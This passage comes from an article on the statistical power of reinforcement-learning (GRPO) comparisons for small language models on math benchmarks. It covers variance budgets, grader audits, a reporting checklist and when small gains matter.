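Two of the gains are close to one point. Qwen3's gain of 0.99 is significant on its own, but not after a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons. SmolLM3's gain of 0.91 could easily be chance, because its three GRPO runs varied far more than Qwen3's. With the deviations shown, detecting a one-point gain would take about two runs per method for Qwen3 and 18 for SmolLM3, although two runs would be too few to estimate the deviation.

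Jang and colleagues chose GRAFT's main setting on the first pair of models and kept it for the other two pairs, which makes the last four rows a fairer test. They chose checkpoints by their scores on the test benchmarks, but did so for both methods. The average gain over the six comparisons was 2.1 points in the first training run, the only one used in the paper's main table, and about 1.7 points in the two later runs, so most of the gain was reproduced.

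### A budget for one claim

Suppose researchers want to show that a change to GRPO improves a small model by one point on competition mathematics. To have 80% power, they need a standard error of at most 1/2.8, or 0.36 points, which is a variance of 0.128.

The table uses the variance formula for a gain with these assumptions:

- The true difference between the methods has a variance of 0.02 across questions.
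- Each model's rollout variance is 0.1, as in the AIME example.
- Each recipe varies by 0.5 points between training runs, which is similar to VEPO.
- The grader misjudges one model but not the other on 1% of questions.

Each trained model answers the questions separately, so additional runs also reduce the rollout error. The first four rows give variances in squared points.

| Source of error | 500 questions, 16 rollouts, 1 run | 5,000 questions, 8 rollouts, 1 run | 5,000 questions, 8 rollouts, 10 runs |
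|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Rollouts | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Training runs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Scattered grading mistakes | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.35 | 0.61 | 0.115 |
| Minimum detectable difference, in points | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.95 |

The first design resembles a typical paper that uses MATH-500. Training is the largest single source of error, but adding questions is the improvement that takes the least compute. One of Jang and colleagues' GRPO runs on Qwen3-1.7B took 12.5 GPU-hours and generated about 178,000 rollouts. At that rate, doubling the test to 1,000 questions would take about one GPU-hour and reduce the variance by 0.43. A second training run of each method would take about 26 GPU-hours and reduce the variance by slightly less.

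On a test with 5,000 questions, the size of the full MATH test set, training accounts for 82% of the variance. A second run of each method would reduce the variance by 0.275, while doubling the rollouts would reduce it by only 0.025. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) found the same pattern in small agents that play grid-based games. Evaluating each trained agent three times instead of once only reduced the seeds needed to detect a five-point difference from 43 to 36.

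With ten runs per method, the experiment can detect a gain of just under one point. At that number of runs, questions and training runs contribute similar amounts of error. Training and evaluation would take about 306 GPU-hours, or roughly $920 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Adding questions would reduce the variance about six times as much per GPU-hour as adding runs, if suitable questions exist.

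The budget also needs to include an audit of the grader, because the table doesn't cover a grader that systematically favours one method. Suppose a second grader disagrees with the first on 2% of answers, nearly always by accepting an answer that the first rejected, and is right in about half of these cases. People could read 200 of these disagreements for each method, drawn from as many different questions as possible. Correcting both scores with the results would introduce a standard error of 0.1 points in the gain, which adds 0.01 to the variance and raises the minimum detectable difference to 0.99 points.

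The number of runs needed depends heavily on the assumed variation of 0.5 points between training runs. About three runs per method would be enough if the variation were 0.25 points, but about 36 would be needed if it were 1.0 point. Researchers should therefore train each method two or three times to estimate the variation before fixing the rest of the budget.

More data of the same kind can't remove every source of uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random variation, which averages out with more data from the same design, from the effects of fixed choices such as temperature and scoring method. Researchers can learn how much those choices matter only by changing them and repeating the comparison.

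### A reporting checklist

This checklist combines recommendations from Xu and colleagues and from Gupta and Joshi with the main points of the budget.

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The smallest gain the experiment could detect | Separates "no gain" from "too little data" |
| Several evaluations of a frozen model | Shows how much change appears without training |
| The score of every training run, with at least three seeds per method | Shows seed variation and failed runs that an average hides |
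| The numbers of questions and rollouts, with a paired interval | Shows how far the result depends on the test |
| The number of settings tried for each method, and the questions used to choose them | Reveals unequal tuning and selection on the test |
| The final checkpoint as well as the best | The best score is partly luck |
| The grader's version, settings and error rates on each model's answers, before and after training | A model can gain points by learning the accepted format |
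| Answer lengths and the share cut off | A token limit can look like a loss of ability |
| Results on a second model family, on newer questions and with random rewards | Shows whether the gain depends on contamination or would appear with almost any training |
| The verdict on every answer | Lets others repeat the tests or regrade the answers |

Most of these items are cheap. In Xu and colleagues' $3,171 study, frozen controls, benchmark construction and safety tests made up 13% of the total cost. Extra training runs are expensive. Three seeds per method are enough to reveal an unstable recipe, but usually not to establish a one-point gain. If each recipe's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, three runs of each can reliably detect only gains of about 1.5 points or more, even with a perfect evaluation.

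### When small gains are useful

Small improvements can add up. Roughly one point of VEPO's 2.2-point gain comes from the simplified method, and slightly more comes from taking the probability of each answer into account. Five independent one-point gains would be valuable, even if no single experiment could establish any one of them.

However, the sum of published gains is poor evidence that gains accumulate. In the earlier example of selective publication, the worthless methods that were published had an average reported gain of 1.8 points. The reported gains of five such methods would add up to nine points, but combining the methods would produce no improvement. Real gains may also overlap if several methods bring out the same ability. Researchers should instead train one model with all the changes and compare it with the original baseline. Detecting a five-point gain takes one twenty-fifth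 as many runs as detecting a one-point gain, so this test needs far fewer runs than proving each part separately.

A one-point lead on many benchmarks can still be due to luck, because the same trained models are usually tested on all of them and a lucky run can raise every score. If six benchmarks gave independent results, a worthless method would lead on all six one time in 64. If the differences on any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, the chance rises to one in seven. The evidence is much stronger when the lead recurs in new training runs, as it did for VEPO's average over six benchmarks.

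Researchers can also use small gains to choose which methods deserve a larger test. This use requires the least evidence, because picking the higher-scoring method is better than picking at random. With a standard error of 2.2 points, a method that is truly one point better will score higher about two thirds of the time. If switching methods has no downside, that may be enough reason to use the higher-scoring one.

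The follow-up then needs new seeds and a plan made in advance, and its estimate should exclude the run that attracted attention. Cao and colleagues found a one-point lead in pass@1 with their main seed, but the average difference over their two later seeds was −0.3 points. GRAFT kept most of its gain under the same check. Jerge and colleagues are now testing NC-GRPO on other model families. Before seeing any scores, they recorded their predictions and the results that would count against those predictions.
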